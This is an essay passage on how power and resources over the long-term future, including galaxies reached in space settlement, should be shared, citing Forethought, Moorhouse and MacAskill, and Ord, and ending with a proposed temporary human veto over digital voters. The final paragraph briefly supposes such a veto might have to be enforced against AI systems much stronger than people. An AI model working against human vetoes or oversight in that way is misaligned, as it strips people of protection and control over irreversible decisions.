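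Having many people in power can help with aims that they share. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on their own private project at 1 and a dollar anyone spends on a shared aim, such as preventing suffering, at 0.01. If ten rulers agreed to give a dollar each to the shared aim, each would get 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is less than the 1 they would get by spending the dollar privately. If 1,000 people shared power and made the same agreement, each would get 10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes the general point and recommends distributing power widely for this reason. The argument works only if people continue to have some aims in common.

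### Uncertainty about what to aim for

A person may not know whether her aims should be linear, logarithmic or saturating. If she thinks the three are equally likely, she might average the losses in the table and conclude that she would lose 41 per cent of what matters if her share fell to 0.01 per cent. But this average arbitrarily treats the whole future as equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with the discovery, around the 1920s, that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than astronomers had thought. Because of that discovery, someone who averaged in this way would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in the same decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give linear views more influence, though they say the question is very difficult and don't draw a strong conclusion.

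Uncertainty about what makes a future good gives a group more reason to want many different people to keep some influence than to want a large share for itself, since its own values may be mistaken. Suppose one person in 1,000 would eventually work out what makes a future good and act on it. If ten people chosen at random control everything, the chance that they include at least one such person is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 people chosen at random, it is about 63 per cent. Someone in a small minority could be outvoted, but she could also persuade others or trade with them.

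### Decisions that nobody can undo

People can learn from a mistake only if they can still correct it. The British Parliament reduced the House of Lords' power in stages, and later governments could have restored some of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first settlement of space could be different, because it would claim essentially all the resources that people will ever have. If a handful of companies divided the galaxies badly, later generations might have no unclaimed resources left to share out.

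Distance would make promises harder to enforce. Ord calculates that of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, only about 2 billion are close enough for travellers to get there and send a signal back. Nobody on Earth could find out whether settlers in the other 18 billion were keeping their promises, or punish them if they weren't. After about 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will no longer be able to affect any other group, but the practical limit on enforcement comes much sooner, when the ships leave. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts. If so, people might solve the commitment problem by building the contract into the machines that travel, but nobody could correct an error in it.

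### How much say over the future is enough

Sufficientarians could set the threshold by what people need for themselves. By Alexander's figure of 400 billion stars, the Milky Way has 50 stars for each of the 8 billion people alive. Reserving it for them would use one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, which even a utilitarian whose aims are linear in resources might accept to avoid a fight. Forethought similarly recommends giving a small share of resources to people whose views are easy to satisfy.

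Fifty stars would be enough for the Welsh speaker, but no number of galaxies would be enough for the utilitarian. Harry Frankfurt might say that she could reasonably be content with 50 stars. That seems fair if she wants the rest for art, but less convincing if she wants to stop people from torturing animals or digital minds on other people's planets. That aim isn't greedy, and owning 50 stars gives her no way to achieve it. A law against torture would help her more than another million galaxies, so for her, having enough has to mean having a say over the rules.

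A group's say over the rules can shrink as others gain the vote, even if the number of stars it owns stays the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which digital beings get the vote and soon outnumber everyone else. If 8 trillion of them voted alongside 8 billion humans, humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes. Each human would still have one vote, like everyone else, but humans would lose on any question that divided the two groups.

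A human veto wouldn't weaken as the number of digital voters grew. Suppose a constitution required three-quarters of humans to agree before anyone could permanently allocate the galaxies. Just over a quarter of humans could then block any allocation. This would protect people from an irreversible decision without giving them control of everything else. But people could use the veto to extort concessions, and it is hard to justify setting the blocking share at a quarter rather than a fifth.

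The House of Lords had a veto, which protected a few hundred families against millions of people with interests of their own. If AI systems turn out to have such interests, a permanent human veto would be equally hard to defend. A veto that lasted a century or two would be easier to justify, because it would give people time to find out whether AI systems have them. It would still have to be enforced, possibly against AI systems much stronger than the people it protected.
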